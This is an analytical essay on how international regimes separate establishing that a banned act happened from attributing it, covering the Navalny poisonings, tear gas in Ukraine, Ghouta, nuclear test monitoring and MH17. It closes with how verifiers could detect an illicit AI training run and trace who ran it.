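Navalny died in a Russian prison on 16 February 2024. Russia said the causes were natural. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that analyses of samples from Navalny had "conclusively confirmed" the presence of epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The Government of Sweden's version, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), calls poisoning "highly likely" to have caused his death. The five states argued that, because he died in prison, Russia had "the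 means, the motive and opportunity" to poison him.

In this case, unlike the earlier ones, governments supplied both the chemical finding and the accusation. They relied on national laboratories and cited no OPCW analysis. Their statement did not explain how they had obtained the samples or who had held them before testing.

Opportunity is the strongest of the three parts of their argument, since the Russian state controlled who could reach a prisoner and what he ate. The state's motive is also clear. The means rule out fewer suspects than they did in Salisbury, where making such pure Novichok probably required a state's facilities. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that somebody had probably made the epibatidine in an ordinary chemical laboratory.

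If somebody did poison Navalny in prison, it is hard to think of a likelier culprit than the Russian state. The finding that epibatidine killed him is less certain, because only the accusing governments had vouched for it. OPCW laboratories could have strengthened that finding by testing portions of the same samples, as they did in the Salisbury case, but they could not have made up for any gap in custody before the samples arrived.

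Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected what he called "absurd insinuations" and said Russia was ready for "a substantive expert discussion based on facts", according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokeswoman said the ministry would comment when it saw laboratory results and chemical formulas. In March Tarabrin accused Western countries of "inventing exotic versions of poisoning" from supposedly classified information, partly to distract from a Russian claim that France and Britain planned to give Ukraine nuclear weapons (TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*).

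He also argued that toxins such as epibatidine fall only under the separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons. Britain's ambassador, Chris Rampling, said in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that the OPCW's Director-General disagreed and had confirmed that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers epibatidine. This meant the OPCW could deal with the allegation, but it did not establish whether the allegation was true.

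The choice of treaty may also have affected how much evidence the accusers had to reveal. A complaint under the biological weapons treaty goes to the UN Security Council and must include all possible evidence. Russia, as a permanent member, would see that evidence and could veto an investigation. Meduza suggests this may be why the five governments announced action only under the chemical treaty.

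On 5 March 2026 they submitted a joint request for clarification under Article IX, paragraph 4. The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) records that Russia replied on 13 March, within ten days, and that the Council's chairperson sent the reply to its members. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France sent another note on 4 May, exactly 60 days after the request. By then, the accusers had reached the stage at which Article IX allows states to seek a special session.

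### Tear gas in Ukraine

The OPCW's three published reports on visits to Ukraine concern CS, a common tear gas. Police may use it, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. Whether its use is a violation therefore depends on who used it and for what purpose, and a laboratory cannot determine either from a sample.

On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something landing in their trench. A soldier went to look and smelled something pungent, and his eyes began to water. He found a silver grenade canister marked "RG-Vo" in Cyrillic, which Ukrainian investigators collected two days later. The OPCW team interviewed witnesses, verified the dates and locations of digital files, and checked the chain of custody. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it.

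A second OPCW report (2025) covered three incidents in October 2024 and found CS in every grenade collected. In the OPCW's third report, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), border guards near Mariivka described intercepting a drone's video signal on 28 February 2025 and watching it approach their dugout. One of them shot the drone down. The laboratories found CS in two grenades recovered with the wreckage and a very low level on the drone's frame.

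Readers could easily tell whom this evidence implicated. The inspectors recorded the Cyrillic markings, described the other side as "opposing troops" and included maps of the territory those troops held. But the OPCW blamed neither country, as The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Found Banned CS Agent in Ukraine-Supplied Samples* (2025) noted. The OPCW also did not conclude that anyone had used CS as a method of warfare.

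Ukraine itself attributed responsibility to Russia. In a July 2025 statement published by the OPCW, it said that Russian institutes made RG-Vo grenades and that Ukrainian forces had none. It cited a video on a Russian unit's Telegram channel that appeared to show a drone dropping one. Ukrainian investigators had also named a Russian colonel as a suspect, accusing him of ordering subordinates to use gas grenades in December 2023.

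Ukraine's defence ministry counted 9,905 cases in which Russian forces had used munitions containing hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and June 2025. Prosecutors had verified 72 of more than 6,000 possible cases reported. The OPCW had confirmed CS in samples from five incidents. Ukraine told other members that the OPCW's three reports had confirmed Russia's violations, but this goes further than the reports do. The case against Russia may well be sound, but its most important step, attributing the grenades to Russian forces, rests on Ukraine's evidence.

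Russia said the reports had no real basis and misled the world. In TASS's *Russian general says OPCW backs all unsubstantiated Ukrainian requests*, a Russian general accused the OPCW of immediately supporting unfounded Ukrainian requests. By then, Russia had made its own request under paragraph 38(e) about 18 test tubes. It said its forces had found them with improvised explosive devices in a Donetsk village that had been taken from Ukrainian forces.

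Russia's mission to the OPCW followed with a paper, *Preparation for the use of toxic chemicals by special services of Ukraine* (2025), which describes the seals and the volume of liquid in each tube. It reports that a defence ministry laboratory identified chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and another kind of tear gas. From this Russia concluded that Ukraine's special services and armed forces had committed a "malicious violation" of the Convention. The paper's only evidence connecting the tubes to Ukraine is where Russian forces found them, and that connection would be no stronger if OPCW experts confirmed every chemical result.

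In October 2025 the OPCW was still discussing with Russia whether the case merited a visit, according to FDD (2025). In March 2026, eight months after asking, Russia was still waiting for a positive answer. Ukraine's first case took two months from incident to published report. There may be good reasons for the difference, but a service limited to chemistry is most credible when both sides in a war can use it. A visit would also have tested Russia's claims.

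### Whether naming by states is enough

| Case | What the OPCW confirmed | Who blamed Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018 | The same very pure nerve agent in both places | Britain and its allies, then a British public inquiry |
| Navalny, 2020 | A nerve agent similar to listed Novichoks | Western governments and two UN special rapporteurs |
| Navalny, 2024 | No OPCW analysis cited | Five European governments |
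| Ukraine, 2024 and 2025 | CS in samples from five incidents | Ukraine and its allies |

In 2018, states prompted a quick and strong response by naming the culprit themselves. Governments expelled 153 diplomats without waiting for the OPCW, and no OPCW body could have ordered the expulsions. Britain could also draw on intelligence that it would have been reluctant to share with an OPCW team, because Russia is a member of the organization.

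When Meduza reviewed these cases in February 2026, none had led to a formal finding that Russia had broken the Convention. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023 and failed to win it back in 2024 and 2025, but this followed its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and may have had little to do with the poisonings. Syria, by contrast, lost its voting rights in 2021 after the IIT had twice identified its air force as a perpetrator.

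The IIT is at most part of the reason for this difference. Russia is far more powerful than Syria was, and members can vote on compliance without a Secretariat report that names a culprit. The accusers' main difficulty is getting enough votes. Statements criticising Russia attracted 56 states in 2020, 45 in 2021 and 59 at the 2024 Conference, while 87 voted to suspend Syria's rights. The Conference decides contested matters by a two-thirds majority of those voting yes or no. If only the 59 states from 2024 voted against Russia, 30 opponents could block them, the same number that supported the Chinese and Russian proposal in November 2018.

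So far, accusations against Russia have mostly persuaded governments that were already inclined to believe them. A finding of responsibility from an OPCW team might persuade some of the uncommitted governments, which cannot check British or German intelligence. The Syrian votes are consistent with this but cannot prove it.

The expulsions also do not seem to have deterred Russia, if the later accusations are correct. Hughes's explanation was that Russia had been willing to accept blame for Salisbury because the attack was partly a public demonstration of its power. An accusation may even be useful to a government with that aim. Such a government might care more about losing its vote in an international organisation, or it might not care about that either.

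Relying on states can also leave some victims without an investigation. The OPCW could examine Navalny in 2020 because he had reached a country that wanted it to. A government that poisons someone at home is unlikely to request a visit, and victims without powerful foreign supporters may never have their samples tested abroad.

Ukraine's conduct suggests that it did not consider its own accusations enough. It had accused Russia of thousands of violations and identified a colonel, but in July 2025 it still asked the Director-General to take steps towards an independent mechanism to investigate the attacks and identify the perpetrators. By March 2026, according to Rampling, the Secretariat had made a more modest commitment to lend technical expertise to an attribution effort that Ukraine would lead.

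## How other international regimes divide the task

Outside the OPCW, governments have drawn the line between occurrence and attribution in different places. Some technical bodies may say that a banned act took place but not who was responsible. The staff who monitor nuclear tests do not say whether a banned act took place at all. Air accident investigators can explain in detail how an aircraft came down without blaming anyone.

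### The UN Secretary-General's mechanism and the Ghouta attack

In 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical, biological or toxin weapons use and "ascertain the facts of the matter". Any member state can bring such a report, and the Secretary-General can act on it without the Security Council, so no permanent member can veto an investigation. The Secretary-General has no standing team. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) explains that the Secretary-General draws on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, and that investigators cannot enter a country that refuses them.

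The OPCW now handles chemical cases in its own member states. No equivalent body exists for biological weapons. *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the mechanism as the only international means of investigating the alleged use of biological weapons. No Secretary-General has yet used it for that purpose.

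It is an open question whether "the facts of the matter" include who was responsible. Jakob and colleagues read the mandate as at least implicitly allowing attribution, but say that the request, the circumstances and the politics of each case would decide whether a mission attempted it. In the 1980s investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used repeatedly against Iran, and Western governments and the Security Council then named Iraq. Iraq was easy to identify because it was the only neighbour at war with Iran. In 2015 the Security Council told the JIM to identify perpetrators, a mandate that UNODA calls "a unique undertaking" compared with earlier UN and OPCW inquiries.

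The mechanism's best-known case is the sarin attack of 21 August 2013 on Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. A UN team was already in the city to investigate earlier allegations. It took 30 environmental samples in the affected suburbs, and most contained sarin or related chemicals. Two laboratories tested blood from 34 survivors; one found signs of sarin exposure in 85 per cent of them and the other in 91 per cent. The United Nations (2013) reported "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried the sarin. The inspectors did not say who was responsible, because their mandate was limited to determining whether chemical weapons had been used (The Moscow Times, 2013).

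But the inspectors had to examine the rockets to show how the sarin arrived, and at two of the five impact sites they could also work out the direction the rockets had come from. In Moadamiyah, a rocket had pierced a screen of plants before hitting the ground, and a line from the crater back through the hole had a bearing of 35 degrees. In Ein Tarma, the engine of a larger rocket was still stuck in soft earth, pointing back along a bearing of 285 degrees. The inspectors published both bearings in an appendix.

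Human Rights Watch (2013) plotted the two lines on a map the day after the report's date and found that they crossed at a base of the Republican Guard's 104th Brigade, about 9.5 kilometres from each site. It called this "highly suggestive" but not conclusive. Its weapons expert, Peter Bouckaert, went slightly further in the Press Herald, saying that the trajectories, if the inspectors had calculated them correctly, seemed to show that the rockets came from government-controlled land.

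Human Rights Watch was right to hedge, because a bearing gives a direction but no distance. The crossing point is the launch site only if both rockets came from the same place and could fly that far. The smaller rocket could, since its maximum range was 9.8 kilometres. Nobody then knew the range of the larger one, and two American analysts, Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, later put it at only about two kilometres. If they were right, the larger rocket cannot have come from the base. That would remove the most specific part of the case against the government, though it would not clear it. The inspectors had also warned that other people had walked over the sites and that some arrived carrying suspected munitions, so evidence was being moved and possibly manipulated.

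The UN team depended on both sides for its safety. The government agreed to the ceasefires, and a local opposition leader took charge of the inspectors once they crossed into rebel territory. Either side might have been less helpful to a team that could accuse it, although no record shows that this is why the Secretary-General left attribution out of the team's mandate.

The most important consequence of the attack also came before any official finding of who was responsible, and even before the UN had published its finding that the attack occurred. Under threat of American air strikes and pressure from Russia, Syria agreed to give up its stockpile and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, two days before the date of the UN report.

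### The nuclear test ban and safeguards

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs more than 300 monitoring facilities, which check the ground, sea and air for shock waves and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

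The CTBTO's data centre sends states both raw and analysed data and leaves them to make the final judgement about a suspicious event, according to Chalmers and Wingo (2024) in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. CTBTO staff do not themselves declare that a nuclear test has taken place. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the centre may screen out events that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear phenomena, and may give each event a numerical score against its screening criteria. If a government asks for help identifying the source of a particular event, the centre's experts will analyse it, but the result counts as the government's own product.

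One reason for this caution is scientific. Chalmers and Wingo cite a British view that no remote method can show unambiguously that an underground event was a nuclear explosion. Somebody must decide how much doubt to accept, and governments kept that decision for themselves. Another reason is probably political. An underground nuclear test needs a shaft or tunnel, a bomb and a large workforce, and hardly anyone could prepare one on a country's territory without its government's involvement. An official who announced a nuclear explosion at a particular test site would therefore also be announcing who was responsible.

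North Korea's sixth test shows how short that step is. On 3 September 2017, seismic stations around the world recorded an event of about magnitude 6 at Punggye-ri, the mountain site of North Korea's five earlier tests. Within hours, North Korean state television announced the successful test of a hydrogen bomb. Even without the broadcast, there was no other plausible suspect, so governments did not need an attribution team, a chain of custody or a witness. The CTBTO (2026) still words this carefully, referring to six tests "conducted and declared by the DPRK", North Korea's official name.

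The argument is very different when the signal is weaker. In February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and another official later gave the event's magnitude as 2.75. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

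On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO stated that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which a Chinese ambassador cited this statement in China's defence. Eleven days later the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but that those data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that.

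The second statement gives China less support than the first seemed to, because a network that cannot reliably identify small explosions will often detect nothing consistent with one even when one has occurred. DiNanno also alleged that China had muffled its tests by conducting them in large underground cavities. Liang cites an American scientific review which estimated that this reduces the apparent size of an explosion in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton explosion could look like one of 10 to 20 tons. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found that the signal had some features of an explosion but that earthquakes can produce similar ones. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, and the public evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

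The two locations the CTBTO gave are roughly 60 kilometres apart, and both are well inside China, near its former test site at Lop Nor. If either event was a nuclear test, it was China's, and nobody in the dispute has suggested otherwise. The dispute is over whether a test took place. An on-site inspection might help to settle that, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force, and even then at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to approve it.

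The treaty's negotiators foresaw cases in which the location would not identify the tester. Under Article IV, inspectors must try to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and gather any facts that "might assist in identifying any possible violator". Chalmers and Wingo give the example of a test in international waters, after which it would be unclear even which government to question. Something like this may have happened on 22 September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel thought it was probably not a nuclear test. Many specialists have since suspected Israel, perhaps with South African help, but no government has admitted responsibility.

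Nuclear safeguards inspectors rarely need to work out whose activity they are examining, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends them to a state, under an agreement with that state, to check whether it has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. If they find noncompliance, the agency's statute requires them to report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that decide how to respond. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

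### Air accidents and Flight MH17

Air accident investigators work under a stricter rule about blame, though for a different reason. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of their work. Their purpose is not to "apportion blame or liability", and any legal proceedings that do so must be separate. After most accidents, people already know who was flying the aircraft and which airline maintained it. The rule is meant to make pilots, controllers and engineers more willing to speak openly about their mistakes. For the same reason, Annex 13 restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings for use outside the investigation.

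The rule was poorly suited to the case of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. On 17 July 2014 the aircraft was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur when a missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting government forces. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Ukraine had the right to lead the investigation because the aircraft came down on its territory, but it delegated that role to the Dutch Safety Board.

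The Board published its final report in October 2015. It concluded that a warhead from a Buk, a Soviet-designed surface-to-air missile system, had exploded just above and to the left of the cockpit. The Board calculated that the missile had come from within an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine. It named nobody, and said that narrowing the area would require further forensic work outside its mandate.

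As at Ghouta, readers could compare a launch area with a map of the front line. The Board's chairman, Tjibbe Joustra, made this largely unnecessary by telling Dutch reporters on the day of publication that pro-Russian rebels had been in charge there. The Board was also drawn into the dispute, even though its report did not name a culprit. On the same day, Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, presented its own experiments and argued for an older missile and a different launch site.

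The Board faulted one government, Ukraine's, for not closing the airspace over the fighting when it had sufficient reason to. This was a legitimate safety finding and perhaps the most useful for other airlines. But because the Board's mandate was limited to prevention, its published report criticised the country where the aircraft was shot down and did not address who had fired the missile.

Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine addressed that question in a separate criminal investigation. They used intercepted telephone calls, witnesses, and photographs and videos of a Buk launcher travelling through separatist territory. In 2016 they traced the launch to a separatist-held field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. In 2018 they concluded that the launcher belonged to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. The Dutch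 and Australian governments formally held Russia responsible the next day.

The location of the field pointed to one side in the war, but it did not show whether separatists or Russian soldiers had operated the launcher, and investigators never publicly identified the crew. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murder for their part in bringing the weapon to the field, and acquitted a fourth. The court also found that Russia had exercised overall control over the separatist forces, which is the looser of the two tests for linking a state to an armed group. It made that finding to classify the conflict, not to hold Russia liable, which a criminal court cannot do. In 2023 prosecutors said they had strong indications that President Putin had approved the supply of the missile system, but not enough evidence to bring a case.

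Dutch law bars courts from using the Safety Board's reports as evidence, so the criminal investigators had to establish the cause of the crash again. This was expensive, but the second inquiry, which had a different purpose and used different methods, also found that a Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft. The OPCW's two teams could not offer this kind of corroboration at Kafr Zeita, where the IIT relied heavily on what the FFM had collected. The two Dutch inquiries were still not fully independent, because both relied on the same wreckage.

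Establishing state responsibility took longest. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to create an international tribunal for MH17. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that oversees the Chicago Convention. They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the convention, under which states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council consists of 36 states and can decide disputes between ICAO members, but a party to a dispute cannot vote on it.

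Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council found the claims well founded in fact and in law. This was the first time ICAO had decided the merits of a dispute between governments. In July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the destruction of the aircraft. Russia still denies involvement and has appealed to the International Court of Justice against the Council's decision.

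The Safety Board took 15 months to determine what destroyed the aircraft. The Council's decision came almost ten years and ten months after the crash, longer than the IIT needed for Kafr Zeita. The delay came from gathering evidence in a war zone, holding a trial, and finding a body in which Russia had no veto. Annex 13 did not cause it, since prosecutors were free to start at once and did.

### How much the location reveals

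Location mostly affects how likely it is that a suspect was responsible, assuming the act occurred. If only one government could have acted at a place, that probability is close to 1, so the case against that government is almost as strong as the evidence that the act occurred.

| Event | Who could have acted there | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Punggye-ri, 2017 | North Korea | Almost nothing |
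| Near Lop Nor, 2020 | China | Whether there was a nuclear explosion |
| Ocean south of Africa, 1979 | Any state with a bomb and a ship or aircraft | Whether there was an explosion, and whose |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Government or rebel forces | Who fired the rockets |
| Eastern Ukraine, 2014 | Ukrainian, separatist or Russian forces | Who fired the missile, and for whom |

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could report that chlorine had been used without accusing anyone because, at least in principle, more than one party might have used it. The CTBTO's staff, however, could seldom report a nuclear test without accusing a government. Negotiators who wanted to keep technical staff out of accusations therefore had to let states decide, under the test ban treaty, whether a test had occurred.

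Location determines how much work remains after investigators have shown that something happened. Almost none remained for Punggye-ri, while MH17 took a five-country criminal investigation. But location does not determine who may make the accusation. IAEA inspectors also work where the responsible state is obvious, and the agency's statute requires them to report noncompliance. A government that accepts safeguards has agreed in advance to let inspectors compare its nuclear material with its declarations. The CTBTO's stations, by contrast, pick up signals from countries that have made no declaration about the event and may not have joined the treaty.

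The location that matters is also where somebody acted, which may be far from where the harm appeared. In Ghouta and eastern Ukraine, investigators had to infer the launch area from the impact. In Salisbury, the nerve agent was on a door handle, but the men the public inquiry held responsible had flown home to Moscow. A biological attack would be even harder to trace. As Jakob and colleagues point out, the germs involved also occur in nature, so an outbreak may not even show that anyone attacked. If someone did, an infected traveller could have carried the disease a long way before doctors noticed it.

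Control of a site is the strongest evidence of responsibility when outsiders cannot easily use the site. A foreign power cannot use another state's nuclear test site without that state's knowledge, but it can send a missile launcher across a border for a day. Companies can also rent computers abroad, which is partly why *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats an AI training run split between firms or jurisdictions as an attribution problem.

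## What detecting an illicit AI training run reveals about who ran it

Several companies and governments can take part in a single AI training run, and each could be a correct answer to the question of who ran it:

- the chip owner, which bought the hardware and may lease it to others;
- the data centre operator, which provides the building, power and network;
- the paying customer, whose name is on the account;
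- the developer, whose staff write the code and decide what to train;
- the host state, where the chips stand;
- the sponsoring state, if a government ordered or directed the run.

A big AI company that trains on its own chips in its own building fills the first four roles itself. In a cloud data centre, which rents chips to outside customers, four different companies may fill them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists two of the resulting problems among the broader challenges for verification: whether to blame a cloud provider or its customer for a violation, and whether a government was behind a company's violation.

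### How a verifier would detect a run

The framework that Baker and colleagues propose covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Organisations that own or use that many chips would confidentially declare what they have and what they do with it. The verifier would then check four things:

- the declared work took place as described;
- the declared work complied with the rules;
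- the declared data centres did no large undeclared work;
- nobody has a large undeclared data centre.

When a declaration turns out to be false, the verifier already knows which organisation made it, but inspectors who find an undeclared data centre may not know who owns or runs it.

To check a declaration, the verifier could rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared training on chips it trusts and see whether the results match. Alternatively, the developer's own chips could sign a certificate recording the code and data that produced a model. A mismatch shows that a particular organisation declared something false, but not who knew it was false; a cloud operator, for example, may have passed on a customer's description in good faith.

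Devices attached to the chips could detect undeclared work. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure power use and temperature. Because the verifier knows where it installed each device, it can trace a suspicious reading to a data centre and its operator, but not to the customer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared jobs account for the traffic. Unexplained traffic would be evidence of undeclared work, but would not show whose work it was.

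Protecting trade secrets could make the customer even harder to identify. Baker and colleagues want equipment that can take in a developer's models and code but release very little, such as whether the work complied. Such equipment would reveal a violation without identifying who was responsible. If governments also wanted the customer's account number, they would have to agree to include it in the output before the equipment was built, or get it from the operator afterwards.

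The verifier could also compare everything a data centre computed with the work it declared. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, calculate a customer's compute like this:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, which provide 48 million chip-hours in 100 days. The declared jobs account for only 30 million, but power readings show that the chips were busy the rest of the time too. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation (the share of peak speed it actually achieves) of 40 per cent, the remaining 18 million chip-hours amount to about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

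If the agreement limits each run to 10²⁵ operations, that gap is large enough to contain a violation, but it could also consist of several smaller, lawful jobs that somebody failed to declare. Network taps might show whether the chips worked together on one model. If they did, the verifier could be confident that a prohibited run had taken place without knowing who ran it.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

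Inspectors could look for undeclared data centres using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal unconcealed facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect.

Finding such a site identifies the host state immediately. It says less about the other participants, who may be using the chips from abroad.

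The chips inside might lead to an owner. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a registry of serial numbers and owners, which would let an inspector look up who owns a particular chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but an inspector can't identify a particular chip's owner from the number of chips each company owns.

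*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on tracking chips through the supply chain rather than trying to spot secret data centres. The recommendation is meant to improve detection, but tracking would also help with attribution. The verifier would have a record of who had owned any chip it had followed from the factory, whereas finding a building by satellite would reveal only its location.

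### What people can reveal

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are the most direct sources of evidence about who ran an illicit training run. An employee who reports a secret run can often name the managers who ordered it and the company that paid for it. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The GPT-4 list apparently omits staff at Microsoft, which helped with the infrastructure, so even a full list of a developer's staff might not include the people who ran the data centre.

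Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewarding informants as the US securities regulator does. The regulator offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes international search warrants, because researchers tend to keep notes on their ideas and experiments. Those notes could connect a run to particular people and confirm or contradict what they say in interviews.

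Witnesses provide weaker evidence of a run's size. An engineer may know that colleagues were training a large model, but not whether it used 8 × 10²⁴ operations or 2 × 10²⁵. Someone with a grievance could also make a false report. A tip about a secret run is therefore most useful when inspectors can use it to identify which data centre to measure.

Intelligence agencies may identify a suspect before they have evidence of a violation. Scher describes how they might search for unknown projects by first listing the people and organisations likely to attempt one. The OPCW's two-stage sequence would be hard to follow here, because agencies would use the list of suspects to find the run.

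Evidence that a government sponsored a run is also most likely to come from intelligence, since cloud billing records are unlikely to show that a minister ordered it. But an intelligence agency may refuse to show other countries how it learned of the order, and they would then have to take the claim on trust, as after the Salisbury poisoning.

### Which methods are ready to use

Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence would need relatively little preparation. The technical methods were much less ready:

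- **Chip security features.** Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with some of the necessary features, and developers have released a limited version of the signed certificates. But researchers have repeatedly broken similar features, and fixing the flaws could mean replacing millions of chips.
- **Network taps.** Engineers still need to design suitable taps or find existing ones that would work. Recording all the traffic between chips would require changes to the hardware that connects them.
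- **Power and temperature sensors.** Precise accounting might take one sensor per chip, and nobody has fully solved the problem of inferring a chip's work from its power use.
- **Trusted computers for checking declarations.** Governments would have to build small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure.

Scher and Thiergart likewise expected most methods to need years of research, but thought inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Some of the technology has since advanced. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing software to estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal. The software could show which country a chip is in, but not who is using it.

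An agreement that took effect soon would therefore depend mostly on inspectors and human sources, who are good at identifying people but poor at measuring compute. This is nearly the reverse of the OPCW's position in Syria. An early AI verifier might know whom it suspected but be unsure whether they had exceeded the limit and so broken the rule.

### A run that involves three states

Suppose an agreement bans all training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors at a cloud data centre in state A find the 18 million undeclared chip-hours from the earlier example. Network taps show that 7,500 chips worked together for the full 100 days. The inspectors do not yet know that a company registered in state B paid for the run, or that its staff in state C directed it.

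On the day they detect an illicit training run, investigators know where it took place, roughly when, how many chips it used and that it exceeded the limit. The table shows what they know about each possible answer to "who ran it?" and what else they would need to know.

| Who | Known on the day of detection | Further records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | State A | None |
| Data centre operator | The company that declared the site | Internal messages and monitoring records, to learn what it knew |
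| Chip owner | Probably the operator | Purchase and lease contracts |
| Paying customer | Unknown | Logs of which account used the chips, invoices and bank transfers |
| Developer | Unknown | Login records, code, experiment notes, employment contracts and interviews in C |
| Sponsoring state | Unknown, and there may not be one | Ownership records in B, the source of the money, government contracts or orders, and intelligence |

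The customer who paid for the training run may be the easiest party to identify, because a cloud company has to know which account to bill. A cooperative company could give inspectors the account holder's name within days, whereas no comparable record existed for the cylinder that fell on Kafr Zeita.

The account holder may not be the developer. The company in B might be a reseller or a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald want chip exporters to collect more information about high-risk customers, including their parent companies, ultimate owners, directors and planned use of the chips. If cloud companies kept similar files, inspectors could start with those. Avellar and Grunewald warn that company records may be incomplete or false, so inspectors would still have to check them against records in B.

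To identify the developer, inspectors would need evidence about who made the decisions. Login records might show that people in State C controlled the run, while employment contracts and messages could show whom those people worked for. The inspectors might need help from three governments. State A would probably like to show that a foreign customer had deceived its data centre. States B and C might prefer not to find out that one of their companies was responsible, and either state might not have joined the agreement.

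Evidence of state sponsorship would be the hardest to get. To attribute the run to a government, investigators would normally need evidence that the government had instructed, directed or controlled it. The company's registration in B and its staff's presence in C would not be enough. A government contract for the model would help, but might not prove that the government had asked for a run above the limit.

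The verifier could announce on the first day, without naming a company, that a prohibited run had taken place in A. Many people would take this as an accusation against A, whose government may have known nothing about the run. Suspicion of the host state is nearly always justified after an underground nuclear test, but when a training run uses a rented data centre, the host government could be the one least involved.

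### How the wording of a rule changes the task

Whether a verifier can find a violation without identifying anyone depends partly on what the agreement bans.

| Rule | What the verifier must know about identity |
|---|---|
| Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |
| Nobody may do so without a licence | Who is training the model, unless the licence covers a specific run |
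| No member state may do so | Whether a member state, or someone acting for it, did |
| Every member state must keep such runs off its territory | Only where the chips are |
| Nobody may train a large model for military use | Usually who the developer is and what it intends |

If the same compute limit applies to everyone, the verifier only has to measure the run. A run of 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations breaks a limit of 10²⁵ whether a university, a company or an army conducted it.

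Under a licensing rule, whether a training run is a violation depends on who ran it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposed agreements and distinguish activities that are banned outright from those that need a licence or monitoring. Proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations and require licences from 10²⁵. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore be lawful only if the developer had a licence. A verifier that detected such a run but did not know who was training the model could report its size but not whether it broke the rule.

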